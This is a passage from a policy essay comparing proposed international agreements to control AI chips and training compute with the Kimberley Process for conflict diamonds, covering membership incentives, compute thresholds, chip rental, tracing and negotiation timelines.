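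The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would reduce the trade that makes membership attractive. It would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations, or a million billion billion. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above that limit. Members could still run existing systems, which would be worth a lot, but companies that now buy chips to train bigger models would need far fewer chips. The council could also cap how many chips factories make each year.

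Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to act if their governments come to fear human extinction, rather than because trade persuades them. They expect the two governments then to use their influence and access to chips to bring in others. The plan is coherent, but the diamond history offers little support for it, because the governments at Kimberley were mostly protecting an industry they wanted to keep growing.

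Belfield's agreement fits the history better, since countries that comply could keep buying large numbers of chips. He recognises that big importers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent the conditions. They might see a division between countries that set the rules and countries that have to meet them, a common complaint about the nuclear treaty. African diamond producers have raised a similar objection to Western proposals to widen the definition of conflict diamonds.

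### Would the founding case fix the rules?

A chip club that grew out of the American controls could inherit a narrow purpose, as the diamond scheme inherited its definition of conflict diamonds from the war against UNITA. Its rules might focus on keeping chips away from China's army and barely cover what members do with their own chips. They would then not apply to a reckless AI company in a member country, just as the diamond scheme's rules did not apply to Zimbabwe's army when it killed diggers at Marange.

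Belfield, like Trager and colleagues, tries to avoid this by making domestic AI regulation a condition of membership, so that members would have to control their own industries before judging anyone else's. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a government would have to license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres those companies use.

One might reply that a chip agreement could not stay unchanged as the diamond definition has, because the technology changes too quickly, so it would have to include a way to update its terms. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can already change the computing threshold in the EU's AI law without a full parliamentary vote. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of the technical body could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30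 days unless the council approved it.

These procedures would help keep the numbers current but would not settle arguments about what the club is for. A government that joined to keep chips from a rival might refuse to let foreigners supervise its laboratories, just as some diamond producers refuse to let the scheme judge their armies. If the founders want the rules to cover members' own conduct, they will probably have to say so at the start.

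### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips have no close equivalent to the diamond campaigns. Shoppers bought diamonds as a symbol, which a link with war could spoil, but companies and governments buy AI chips for what they can do. Many people worry about AI, and Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. They can pressure politicians and stop paying for AI services, but most of them do not buy the chips that a club would control.

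A diamond also has to reach its buyer, whereas a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet. Certificates and sealed containers would not stop this, so a chip club would need rules for data centres as well as for shipments. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring licences for operators with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips and barring those operators from serving unlicensed AI companies.

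Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent chips in member countries, provided that inspectors could monitor their use. They mention a ban on renting as a possible further step. Allowing rentals would weaken the incentive to join, but inspectors could monitor outsiders that rent from members, which they could not do if those outsiders built their own data centres.

Chips are easier to trace than diamonds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes an international register of AI chips, each with a unique physical identifier. Building a factory to make untraced "ghost chips" close to the leading standard would be very hard.

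It is less clear how a club should treat chips that people already own. Because chips age quickly, an amnesty like the EU's for existing diamond stocks might be acceptable if the club only wanted to keep outsiders from catching up. Scher and colleagues reject that approach because they want to prevent even one dangerous project. In their view, the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

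UNITA was also a much weaker target than China. It had no seat at the UN, was losing most of its foreign allies and went on to lose the war. China can veto Security Council resolutions, retaliate against countries that join a club, and make some AI chips of its own. If it sold those chips to other countries outside the club, those countries would lose less by not joining.

Belfield judged in 2024 that a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry was years, if not decades, away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and not only because of smuggling. If Chatham House is right, a club without China would lose influence over time. Including China would require giving it a large say in the rules.

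### Would there be enough time?

The diamond scheme started 34 months after the Fowler Report, partly because governments decided not to negotiate a treaty. Some other agreements have taken longer and others less time. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but had no model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, according to Belfield. Trager and colleagues write that 52 governments negotiated the founding convention for civil aviation in about a month in 1944.

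The diamond talks took 34 months, and AI can change a great deal in that time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. If that continued, it would grow roughly fiftyfold in 34 months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, which would reduce it by a factor of about 22 over the same period.

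Under their proposed limits, owners could keep a cluster equal to 16 H100s outside the monitored sites. Such a cluster would currently take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. After 34 months of progress at that rate, it could produce an equally capable model in about a month. Negotiators who agreed early on a safe size for unmonitored clusters would have to revisit it before the talks ended.

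American policy has also changed direction several times since January 2025, so foreign governments negotiating during that time would have had to keep adjusting.

Ansari finds that the checks most useful for a treaty, such as meters on a chip that count its calculations, are also the least developed. They would need 18 months to four years of research, then about four more years to become common enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, and even the shortest estimate is nearly twice as long as the Kimberley talks. Ansari warns that chip production is meanwhile becoming less concentrated, which will make such checks harder to introduce.

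The governments in the Kimberley Process started before everything was ready. A chip club could likewise start with sales records, serial numbers and visits to data centres, and add better checks as they became available. Belfield proposes building a system in stages, as do Scher and colleagues.

But a club that starts early on easy terms may struggle to tighten them later. Once governments had joined the diamond scheme, any one of them could block stricter terms. The founders of a chip club could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on dates for tougher inspections and on a voting rule that stops any single member from blocking them.
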